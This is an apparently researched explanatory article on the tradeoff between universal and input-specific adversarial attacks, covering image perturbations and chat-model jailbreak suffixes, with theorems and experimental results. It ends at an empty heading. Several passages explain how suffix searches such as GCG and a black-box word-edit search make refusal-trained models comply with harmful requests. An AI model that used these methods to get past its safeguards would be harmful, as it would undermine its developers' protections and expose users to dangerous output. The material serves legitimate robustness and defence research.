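# The tradeoff between universality and attack strength in adversarial perturbations and suffixes

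## Universal and input-specific attacks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model produce an output its developers did not intend. The change can be a faint pattern added to a photograph that makes an image classifier mistake a dog for a bus. It can also be a short string of text at the end of a chat message that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. An attacker can search for a new change for every input, or search once and reuse the result. Reuse saves a lot of work, but a reusable change usually has to be larger, or it fails more often.

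### Perturbations and budgets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Researchers measure this similarity with a norm, a formula that calculates the overall size of the changes as a single number.

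Two norms are very common, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines both. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the size of the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. A popular choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 10 steps on the 255-step scale, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021).

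The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as smaller. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Shifting each number by 10 gives a faint haze with an ℓ∞ size of 10 and an ℓ2 size of about 3,880. Changing a single number from 0 to 255 gives a speck whose size is 255 under either norm. The speck is therefore about 15 times smaller than the haze under ℓ2 but about 25 times larger under ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, so any budget is a convention about what counts as small.

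### Suffixes and refusals

Chat models are usually refusal-trained, meaning that their developers have trained them to decline requests for harmful information, such as how to build a bomb. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker appends to such a request to make the model comply. A suffix doesn't have to be invisible, so the limit is on its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allowed 20 tokens, and *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) allowed up to 32.

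The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. In work on images it is often called the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Label changes are easy to count, but chat responses need a human or automatic judge, and judging them has become harder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from refusal training in GPT-5 to a method that scores the safety of the response itself and multiplies that score by a helpfulness score. A model trained this way may give a harmless overview of a dangerous subject, which a judge that only looks for refusals would wrongly count as a successful attack.

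Two success rates can therefore differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison makes sense only when both rates validly estimate comparable quantities. Whether they do depends on the criteria for success, the mix of harmful requests, the attacker's resources and the rule for counting repeated tries. Image research has this problem too. Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) define the success rate in *ROOM* as one minus the classifier's accuracy. By that definition, the success rate against a classifier that mislabels a fifth of ordinary images is 20% before any attack, while the fooling rate is zero.

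### One input, many inputs, many models

An input-specific attack is a perturbation or suffix that the attacker searches for afresh for one input. A universal attack is one fixed perturbation, suffix or prompt template that the attacker applies unchanged to many inputs. The standard formal definition comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Let μ be a distribution of images and let k(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x. A perturbation v is universal if it meets two conditions:

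- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from μ

The first condition is the budget, written here as ξ instead of ε. The second requires v to change the label with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the largest share of images on which v may fail. The study set ξ to 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm, each about 4% of the norm of an average image, and found perturbations of that size that fooled six well-known networks on most images.

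Universality is a matter of degree, and whoever runs the test chooses the threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report on deployed chat models from the research group FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains of harm. A template that works on four in five requests about explosives and on none about hacking would qualify. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likens universal jailbreaks to "master keys", which suggests broader success than the FAR.AI standard requires.

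Input-specific and universal attacks can be placed on one scale by their sharedness, s, which is the number of inputs that must share one perturbation. An attack is input-specific at s = 1 and becomes more universal as s grows.

An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not built against, which is separate from whether it works across many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked, to some extent, across both images and networks. But an attack can easily have one property without the other. A perturbation made for one photograph may fool five networks, while a suffix that works on hundreds of requests to one chatbot may fail on another chatbot.

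Transfer matters to attackers without white-box access to the target model, who can build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. White-box access means knowing everything about the model, including its internal parameters. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and read the outputs.

### How the searches work

For images, the usual method is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to its work on robust training. The attacker needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The search starts from a random point within the budget and moves every value a small step in the direction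 that increases the loss. If the result exceeds the budget, the search moves it to the nearest point within the budget, which is the "projection". The search then repeats the process from the new point.

Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times on each of several images from two small-image datasets and got very similar final losses each time. Better perturbations could still exist, but other gradient methods seem unlikely to find them. At least for small images, the input-specific attack in a comparison with a universal one is probably close to the strongest that gradient methods can find.

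Making the attack universal takes one change to the objective. Write L(x + v, y) for the loss on image x, whose correct label is y, after the attacker adds v:

- Input-specific: for each image xᵢ, choose its own vᵢ to maximise L(xᵢ + vᵢ, yᵢ).
- Universal: choose a single v to maximise L(x₁ + v, y₁) + … + L(xₙ + v, yₙ).

*Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of attacks on pathology images, uses this sum. The 2016 method instead went through the images one at a time. For each one not yet fooled, it added the smallest extra push that would change the label, then trimmed the total back to the budget. Taking gradient steps on small batches of images was 13 times faster, according to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

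An input-specific attacker can always set every vᵢ equal to v, so at the same budget the best input-specific attacks do at least as well as the best universal one on the same inputs. In practice, however, searches do not always find the best attack, so a universal attack can do better than input-specific ones in measured results.

Text is harder to search because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. Zou and colleagues addressed this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It minimizes a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will continue. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tests a random sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. For a universal suffix, it sums the losses over many requests, adding each new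 request only after the suffix works on the earlier ones. Summing the losses over several models as well makes the suffix more likely to transfer.

Liu and colleagues devised a search that, unlike GCG, does not need white-box access to the models it searches on. They attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They made random word-level edits to a suffix and kept the versions that moved the probabilities in the intended direction. To find a universal suffix, they averaged the effect over ten documents.

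A search of this kind can overfit, finding an attack that works only on the inputs it has seen. The test of universality is therefore success on held-out inputs, which were not used to build the attack. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on 25 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Success on the original 25 alone would only establish an attack with s = 25. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to build each perturbation and 50,000 different ones to test it.

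### Offline and online cost

An attacker does offline work once, before any target is known, and online work again for each target. Cryptanalysis has long used this distinction. *Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first prepares a stored "advice string" and only then receives the challenge it must solve. Guesmi and colleagues apply the same distinction to adversarial attacks. They give a universal perturbation unlimited offline time and no online time, and a conventional input-specific attack the reverse. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems that learn by trial and error, likewise describes universal perturbations as computed entirely offline, with negligible extra computation when they are used.

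With GCG's settings, a run of 500 rounds with 512 trial suffixes in each makes 256,000 trials for one request. A universal search over 25 requests scores each trial on up to 25 of them, so it takes at most about as much computation as 25 separate searches. From the 26th request onward, the universal attack takes less computation overall than separate searches, provided the suffix works. Against a single target, a universal search would waste computation.

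Some attacks fall between universal and input-specific. Guesmi and colleagues compute a rough pattern offline and then refine it for each image, which made projected gradient descent converge up to 12 times faster. An attacker can also store an attack library of k universal attacks and try them in turn on each input, making up to k attempts online.

### Three meanings of strength

People call an attack "stronger" when it needs a smaller change to the input, succeeds more often, or costs less to find. Zhang and colleagues sort image attacks by the first two criteria. Some methods minimize the perturbation needed to cause an error, and others maximize the number of errors within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Timm and colleagues report the third as the average dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak.

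Two measures show how much weaker a universal attack is than input-specific attacks. The budget ratio is the smallest budget at which a universal attack reaches a given success rate, divided by the smallest budget at which input-specific attacks reach it. The success gap is the input-specific success rate minus the universal one at the same budget. Suppose that separate perturbations fool 80% of images at a budget of 2 and all of them at a budget of 10, while a shared perturbation fools 80% at a budget of 10. The budget ratio at 80% success is then 5, and the success gap at a budget of 10 is 20 percentage points. The same universal attack therefore looks five times weaker by the first measure but only a fifth weaker by the second.

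Both success rates also depend on how thoroughly each type of attack was searched for. Liu and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each of 180 documents and succeeded on 58 of them, about a third. Their universal suffixes, one per dataset, flipped 43% of unseen documents under the same 32-token limit, which makes the success gap negative. The separate searches could have found any of those universal suffixes, so they probably stopped short of the best suffix for each document.

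Reducing this comparison to one number requires either fixing two of the three quantities and reporting the third, or deciding how many percentage points of success equal a unit of budget or an hour of computing. An attacker with one valuable target and plenty of time will choose differently from one with a million targets and a fraction of a second for each. A useful comparison should therefore measure how much an attacker loses by reusing an attack at a given budget, success rate and amount of searching.

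## What theory says about one perturbation for many inputs

It follows from arithmetic alone that, at an equal budget, the best universal attack cannot beat the best input-specific attacks. The size of the loss in attack strength is harder to determine. It depends on the norm and on how similar the changes needed for different inputs are, and most known theorems give only upper limits.

### The risk inequality

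Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, compare attacks by their risk, which is the average loss over a distribution of inputs. Write S for the set of all perturbations within the budget, and E for the average over inputs x with correct labels y. They define three risks:

- Expected risk, with no attack: E[ L(x, y) ]
- Universal risk: max over v in S of E[ L(x + v, y) ]
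- Adversarial risk: E[ max over v in S of L(x + v, y) ]

The universal and adversarial risks differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. On each input, any perturbation v in S causes at most as much loss as the worst perturbation in S for that input, so the average loss from v is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every v in S, including the one with the highest average loss, so the universal risk is at most the adversarial risk. The expected risk is the lowest of the three if S includes the zero perturbation, because a universal attacker can then choose to change nothing.

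Suppose an attacker has two images and only three perturbations to choose from, with these losses:

| Perturbation | Loss on image 1 | Loss on image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best universal choice is C, with an average of 4, although it is not the best choice for either image. An input-specific attacker uses A on the first image and B on the second, for an average of 5. The universal and input-specific risks are equal only if a single perturbation is the worst one for almost every input.

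If the loss is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the risks become success rates, so the true success gap is never negative. The true budget ratio is never below 1, because any budget large enough for a universal attack is also large enough for input-specific ones. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found v, so it also covers held-out inputs. The inequality applies to suffixes too, with S as the set of all strings of up to 20 tokens, for example, because the proof doesn't depend on norms or pixels.

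### Between one input and all of them

Mummadi and colleagues also cover the cases in between. They split a batch of b inputs into groups of s, and the attacker finds one shared perturbation for each group. Writing ρ(s) for the resulting risk, they show that

ρ(1) ≥ ρ(2) ≥ ρ(4) ≥ … ≥ ρ(b) ≥ universal risk,

where ρ(1) is the adversarial risk. Consider a group of four with its best shared perturbation. Split it into two pairs and give both pairs that same perturbation, and the loss stays as it was. Each pair can then switch to something that suits it better, so the loss can only rise. The last step in the chain is the risk inequality again: an attacker who fits a perturbation to b sampled inputs does at least as well on them, on average, as the best perturbation for the whole distribution.

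The size s doubles because the proof requires every larger group to be the union of two smaller ones. With randomly drawn groups, the risk also can't rise when s grows by one. The average loss over s + 1 inputs equals the mean of the s + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one input at a time, and an attacker could do better by choosing a separate perturbation for each of those averages.

The chain shows that the risk cannot rise as s grows, but not how quickly it falls. The risk might drop sharply between s = 1 and s = 2 and then level off, or barely drop at all. The chain also describes success only on the inputs that the attacker used to build the perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues warn that a perturbation shared by a small group overfits to that group, so it may be a poor universal attack. With a perfect search, success on the inputs used to build the perturbation falls toward the universal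 risk as s grows, but no perturbation can exceed that risk on held-out inputs.

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) defines a different set of in-between cases. It calls a perturbation k-common if it fools the classifier on at least k inputs. Each input gets the k-common perturbation that is worst for it, so the perturbation can differ between inputs but must be k-common. The average loss is an upper bound on the universal risk as long as k is no larger than the number of inputs that the best universal perturbation fools. Raising k shrinks the set of allowed perturbations and tightens the bound.

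Nobody can compute that largest allowed k in practice, so Xu and Singh used k = 2. They trained image classifiers to be provably robust against an approximation of this smaller pool. These classifiers were up to 10.3% more accurate on ordinary images than those trained with methods that protect each input against its own worst perturbation. A defender who faces only universal attacks therefore loses accuracy by guarding against input-specific ones.

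### When a universal attack appears to win

Measured results sometimes appear to violate the inequality, as they did for the suffixes of Liu and colleagues. Zou and colleagues measured a similar reversal on Llama-2, a chat model from Meta. The inequality still holds in both cases, because the reversals occurred when a weak input-specific search missed a working attack within its budget.

This assumes that both rates come from the same inputs, the same budget and the same test of success. With different samples, chance alone can produce a small reversal. If those conditions hold, we can correct a reversal by adding the universal attack to the candidates in each separate search and keeping whichever works, so that the success gap can't be negative.

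A positive gap can also be wrong. Mummadi and colleagues point out that a real search gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. The same is true of the universal risk, so a measured gap is the difference between two underestimates and can be too large or too small.

They also identify a problem with universal searches in particular. The usual loss for image classifiers has no upper limit, so a search that maximizes the total loss across images can use the whole budget to make the classifier extremely confident in a few errors, while leaving many other images correctly labelled. To prevent this, they cap the loss on each image at its value when the correct label's probability falls to 20%. An experiment without such a cap may make universal attacks look weaker than they are. This may be the more common error in work on small images, where input-specific searches are probably already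 close to their limit.

### Norms and directions

How much sharing costs depends first of all on the norm. Suppose there are n images, and the classifier changes its label for image i as soon as the i-th number in that image rises by 1. An input-specific attack raises one number by 1, so its size is 1 under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A perturbation that works on all n images has to raise all n numbers:

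v = (1, 1, …, 1), with ‖v‖₂ = √n and ‖v‖∞ = 1.

For 100 images, the budget ratio is 10 under ℓ2 but only 1 under ℓ∞. A shared perturbation doesn't need a larger budget under ℓ∞ because each image's attack changes a different pixel value, and changing more values by the same amount doesn't increase the ℓ∞ norm.

This advantage disappears if each image needs a change that is spread over every pixel. Take four images with four pixel values each, and let these be the directions in which they need a push:

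½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(−1, 1, 1, −1)

The directions are again orthogonal, with ℓ2 length 1. Suppose each image's label changes once the perturbation's component along that image's direction reaches 1. An input-specific attack can use the direction itself, whose ℓ∞ size is ½. The shared vector (1, 1, 1, −1) has a component of exactly 1 along all four directions. Its ℓ2 size is 2 and its ℓ∞ size is 1, and no smaller vector works under either norm. The budget ratio is therefore 2, or √4, under both norms. Projected gradient descent under ℓ∞ usually changes nearly every pixel, so real attacks probably resemble this case more than the one where sharing required no larger budget.

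The angle between the pushes that different images need also matters. Suppose one image needs a certain pixel value to rise by 1 and another needs the same value to fall by 1. No single vector can do both, however large the budget, so the budget ratio is 1 at a success rate of 50% and undefined above that. If two images need unit pushes separated by an angle θ, the shortest vector that works for both points halfway between them and has ℓ2 length 1/cos(θ/2). That length is 1 for identical pushes, about 1.41 at a right angle, 2 at 120 degrees and about 11.5 at 170 degrees.

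In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) show how to prove that two inputs have no common adversarial perturbation even though each has one of its own. Checking each input separately cannot prove this, because each is vulnerable on its own. They calculate a linear lower bound on each input's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. They then look for weights that make the weighted average of the two bounds non-negative for every perturbation within the budget. If such weights exist, no perturbation within the budget can make both margins negative.

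In the example where two inputs need opposite changes to the same pixel, let t be the change in that pixel's value. The margins are 1 − t and 1 + t. Their average is 1 for any t, so at least one margin is always positive and no single perturbation can fool both inputs. For a real network the linear bounds are only approximate, so the method can fail to find a proof even when one exists.

### Flat decision boundaries

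Real classifiers have far more inputs and directions than these examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, derived two general bounds from the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes. For an input x, let r(x) be the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes its label. The length of r(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, and r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle. For simplicity, they assume that this length, the input-specific minimum, is 1 for every input, so the length of a universal perturbation is also its budget ratio.

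Their flat theorem assumes that the boundary near each input is a flat surface, so a perturbation crosses it once its component along r(x) reaches 1. It also assumes that the vectors r(x) for different inputs lie close to a shared subspace with m dimensions, where m is much smaller than d, the number of values in an input. "Close" means that the part of r(x) inside the subspace has a length of at least 1 − ξ. (The symbol ξ stood for the budget in the 2016 definition of a universal perturbation, but here it measures this misfit.) Under these assumptions there is a vector v with

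‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, either x + v or x − v gets a new label.

In the proof, v is a random vector of length ρ in the m-dimensional subspace. Such a vector typically has a component of around ρ/√m along any given direction. If ρ is a large enough multiple of √m, the component along r(x) is therefore at least 1 for most choices of v. Each input then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of changing its label under either v or −v. The average success rate over all choices of v is therefore also at least 1 − δ, and at least one v must match or exceed that average.

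With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is about 82, so an attack that fools 80% of inputs needs at most about 82 times the input-specific minimum, provided the attacker may use either sign. Random noise ignores the subspace, so it corresponds to m = d, and the formula gives about 3,200 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The advantage over noise is large, but most universal attacks would still be impractical at 82 times the minimum. With m = 100, the bound also rises steeply with the success rate, reaching about 1,650 for 99% of inputs.

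The perturbation needed can be much smaller than the formula gives. If every input needs the same perturbation, then m = 1 and the budget ratio is 1, but the formula gives 8.2 at δ = 0.2. In the example with 100 orthogonal axes, fooling 80 of the images takes a vector of length √80, or about 8.9, but the formula gives 82. No shorter vector works in that example, so the growth with √m is real, but the factor in front of √m is very loose.

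If the boundaries are flat, a vector v that fools a share p of the inputs must have a length of at least √(p/λ), where λ is the largest average squared component of the vectors r(x) along any one direction. This is because v has a component of at least 1 along r(x) for each input it fools, so its average squared component over all inputs is at least p, and that average is at most λ‖v‖₂². If all inputs need the same push, λ is 1. For n orthogonal axes it is 1/n, which again gives √80 for 80 of 100 images.

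*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses a related calculation to attack neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. One of its methods calculates a universal direction from the average products of the gradients for different signals, without a step-by-step search. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, similarly build universal attacks from input-specific ones. These constructions can only work if the directions needed for different inputs overlap considerably.

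The flat theorem is weaker than it looks because it lets the attacker choose the perturbation's sign for each input. Trying both v and −v means using two perturbations, while a single universal perturbation has one sign. The theorem guarantees only that the better of the two signs fools at least half of 1 − δ of the inputs, or 40% when δ = 0.2. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, a small perturbation with one sign can fool the classifier on only half of the inputs, as with the opposite pushes above.

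The theorem works well for linear classifiers with L classes, because their boundary directions span only L − 1 dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that it only partly explains deep networks, whose boundary directions usually span more dimensions than there are classes. The bound is then too large to explain the small universal perturbations seen in experiments.

### Curved decision boundaries

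Their other theorem relies on curvature. If the boundary bends around an input like the wall of a round room, the attacker can reach the boundary by moving sideways as well as by moving straight toward its nearest point. If the boundary bends this way along the same sideways directions for most inputs, a single sideways push can work on most of them.

More exactly, the curved theorem assumes a shared subspace with m dimensions. For most directions v in it, the boundary must have a curvature of at least κ in the plane that contains r(x) and v. Let β be the largest share of directions for which this fails. There is then a single vector, with no choice of sign, that fools at least a share 1 − δ − β of inputs and satisfies

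‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

A larger m now helps the attacker. The proof again picks v at random from the subspace, so v might point away from the nearest part of an input's boundary. But in a subspace with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given r(x), so v rarely points far in the wrong direction, and the boundary curves enough for v to cross it.

The bound shrinks as κ grows, but it never falls below √2, because the theorem's conditions limit κ to at most ½. In each plane, the inequality in the proof confines the region where x keeps its label to a disc of radius 1/(2κ). (The paper's statement of the model prints this inequality the wrong way round.) No perturbation shorter than 1 can change any label in these units, so the region must contain every point within distance 1 of x, and 1/(2κ) must be at least 1.

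With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the curved bound compares with the flat bound of 82 as follows:

| Curvature κ | Bound on the length of v |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the maximum) | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.0033 | 82 |

Strong shared curvature could therefore reduce the size of a shared perturbation to less than twice the input-specific minimum, but very weak curvature gives no better guarantee than flatness. Curvature also lets one perturbation work for inputs that would otherwise need opposite pushes. Suppose two inputs have their nearest boundary points in opposite directions, and both boundaries curve with κ = 0.1 along a common sideways direction. A sideways push of length 3 reaches both boundaries.

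### Tests of the curvature explanation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for shared curvature in LeNet, a small early image network that they trained on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They estimated the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 training images, averaged the results, and kept the directions with the highest average curvature. They then measured the curvature along random combinations of these directions near 1,000 images they had not used to choose them. The average curvature near these new images was clearly positive when they kept only a few directions.

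They then drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2016 search method achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from a subspace of boundary directions r(x), which is the subspace the flat theorem suggests, had lower fooling rates. Universal perturbations from the 2016 method also pointed in strongly curved directions, both in LeNet and in the larger CaffeNet, although that method does not select for curvature. The boundaries were nearly flat along random directions.

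This is good evidence that universal perturbations exploit shared curvature, at least in these networks, but it doesn't confirm the numbers in the theorem. The theorem requires a minimum curvature in every direction within each plane, throughout the region the perturbation can reach. The tests measured average curvature at single points on the boundary, so they don't provide a value of κ for predicting the budget ratio from the formula. The networks, which also included VGG-16 and Network in Network, all date from 2014 or earlier.

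Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found further support for this link in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, which repeated the curvature analysis on the boundaries between one class and all others. The limits that curvature places on the distance to the boundary were largely shared across images. Mummadi and colleagues report that the paper also presents evidence that a network is vulnerable in the same directions it relies on to classify ordinary images. If so, suppressing the shared curved directions, as the 2017 paper advised defenders to do, would also reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

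Mummadi and colleagues suggest re-examining this finding on networks trained to resist attacks. An undefended network assigns almost all perturbed images to the same wrong class, but a defended network's errors are more varied. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that how easily an attacker can fool the classifier on an input depends on the distance to the boundary, not the boundary's shape. Curved directions and vulnerable directions are correlated in neural networks, but curvature alone doesn't explain why the boundary is so close.

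### How training creates shared directions

Theorems from the 2020s trace shared weaknesses to training. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Their decision boundaries are made of flat pieces. The training data are n points of length √d, nearly at right angles to one another, in two classes that each make up a fixed share of the data.

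Gradient training, taken to its limit, provably produces a network that a single short vector z can fool on every training point. The length of z is at most of order √(d/n), and the attacker changes the predicted labels by subtracting z from the points in one class and adding it to the points in the other. Other networks of the same type classify the same points correctly and resist all perturbations much shorter than √d, but training doesn't lead to them.

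The illustration again uses orthogonal axes, with d training points, each on its own axis, half of them positive and half negative. In the robust network, every hidden unit responds to one training point and stays inactive at the others by a wide margin. The fragile network has smaller weights, which training favours, and every training point sits at the edge of activating all the other units. A perturbation can therefore slightly activate all the units of the opposite class, and their small contributions add up.

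For d = 100, the smallest perturbation that changes the label of one positive point in the robust network has size about 7.1. The smallest that works on all 50 positive points has size about 9.9, which is 1.4 times as large. In the fragile network the sizes are 1.40 and 1.41, so a perturbation shared within a class needs to be only about 1% larger. No small perturbation works on both classes, so a universal attack with a small budget can succeed on at most half the points, while a library with one perturbation for each class can succeed on all of them.

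The proof requires fewer training points than dimensions, but Vardi and colleagues found the same effect beyond that limit. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions. At least 92% of the points had margins close to the smallest in the training set. A single perturbation z, much shorter than √d, changed the labels of all of these points when applied with the appropriate sign. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

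Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to unseen inputs and larger training sets. Their data form k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and the shared vector has length at most of order √(d/k). The vector depends only on the data distribution, so it works on almost all new inputs and on every network that training could produce, again with a different sign for each class. They attribute this to the trained network being sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, much like a linear classifier. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a similar mechanism, in which each hidden unit learns a weighted average of useful features instead of a single one.

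These results come closer than the curvature theorems to explaining why universal perturbations can be small, but they apply only to simple networks and artificial data, with two classes and a choice of sign. Their bounds omit constant factors, and they limit the size of the shared perturbation but don't show how much smaller an input-specific one could be. Apart from worked examples like the one above, the results don't give a budget ratio.

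### What carries over to text

Of all these results, only the risk inequality and the sharedness chain apply directly to suffixes. The others don't, because an attacker can't add half a token or reverse a token's sign, and a limit on length doesn't define distances or angles between suffixes. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, but the attacker can only use lists that correspond to real tokens, so there may be no suffix that moves the input in a direction that would work for many requests.

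The closest equivalent of the orthogonal axes may be a set of requests that each need their own string. If the strings didn't interfere with one another, the attacker could join n of them into a suffix n times as long, so the length would grow faster than √n. But tokens affect each other, and a single phrase might work on many requests with no extra length. We can't tell from theory which case is more typical.

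These bounds also don't account for how hard it is to find the perturbation. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) limits the attacker's computation, but only for attacks meant to fool every model. For suffixes shared across many requests, the loss in attack strength has to be measured experimentally.

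## Experiments on images: how much larger the shared perturbation must be

The loss of attack strength from sharing a perturbation is easiest to measure on images, because an experimenter can set the pixel budget to any value and measure the success rate. Most studies fixed one budget and reported one success rate, which gives at best a success gap. Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that works for each kind of attack, but they published both budgets for only one task.

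### The 2016 study

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* by adding up small input-specific pushes, one image at a time, and trimming the total to the budget. They measured the fooling rate after each pass through the images and stopped once it exceeded a target. Several passes are necessary because trimming the total, or adding a push for a later image, can undo the effect on an earlier one. They didn't search for the smallest perturbation that reaches the target, so the procedure can't directly give a budget ratio.

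The building set had 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. On the 50,000 held-out photographs, the fooling rates were:

| Network | ℓ∞ size 10 | ℓ2 size 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Each of these fooling rates was at most 2.4 percentage points below the rate on the images used to build the perturbation, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. When the perturbation was built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet fell to just over 30%. The ranking of the networks also depends on the norm. VGG-16 had the highest fooling rate of the six under ℓ2 but the second lowest under ℓ∞.

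These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks are small by current standards and had no defences. Higher rates were also possible. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) describes a newer search that outperformed earlier methods on all five of the older networks it attacked, by over 2% on GoogLeNet.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether any perturbation of the same size would have worked. On CaffeNet, at an ℓ2 size of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled 85% of images and random noise fooled 10%. They also took an input-specific perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, scaled it to the same size and added it to all the other images. According to the 2017 conference poster for *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, none of the alternatives fooled more than 45% of images. An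 attacker who wants a reusable perturbation therefore has to search for one, because enlarging a perturbation made for a single image works much less well.

### An estimate of the budget ratio

The study didn't report input-specific attacks at the same budget, but its results allow a rough estimate of how much larger the universal perturbation was. For most images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d · ‖r‖₂ at about 20,000, where d is the number of values in an image and r is the smallest input-specific perturbation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so ‖r‖₂ is about 52. The universal perturbation had a norm of 2,000, roughly 39 times as large.

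The true ℓ2 budget ratio at 85% success was probably lower than 2,000/52, or about 38. The universal length of 2,000 was chosen in advance, so a shorter universal perturbation might have done as well. And 52 is the length for a typical image, while input-specific attacks that fool 85% of images must also fool some that lie further from the boundary, which takes longer perturbations. But the input-specific perturbations r came from an approximate search, so the shortest ones that work may be shorter than 52, which would raise the ratio.

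Another of their experiments can be used to check the flat-boundary theory. They collected the directions of r for many images and kept the 100-dimensional subspace that best captured them. A random vector of length 2,000 in this subspace fooled nearly 38% of new images. Such a vector typically has a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any one image's r. If boundaries are flat, it fools the image when that component is at least 52 and has the right sign. If the components follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, this should happen for about 40% of images.

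The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that every r lies entirely in the subspace and has the same length. But the agreement suggests that treating the boundaries as flat describes random directions in the subspace fairly well. On flat boundaries, a random direction with a fixed sign can't fool more than half of the images on average, however long it is. The search reached 85%, so it must have found a direction where the pushes for different images mostly point the same way, or where the boundaries curve toward the perturbation.

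### Searching for the smallest budget

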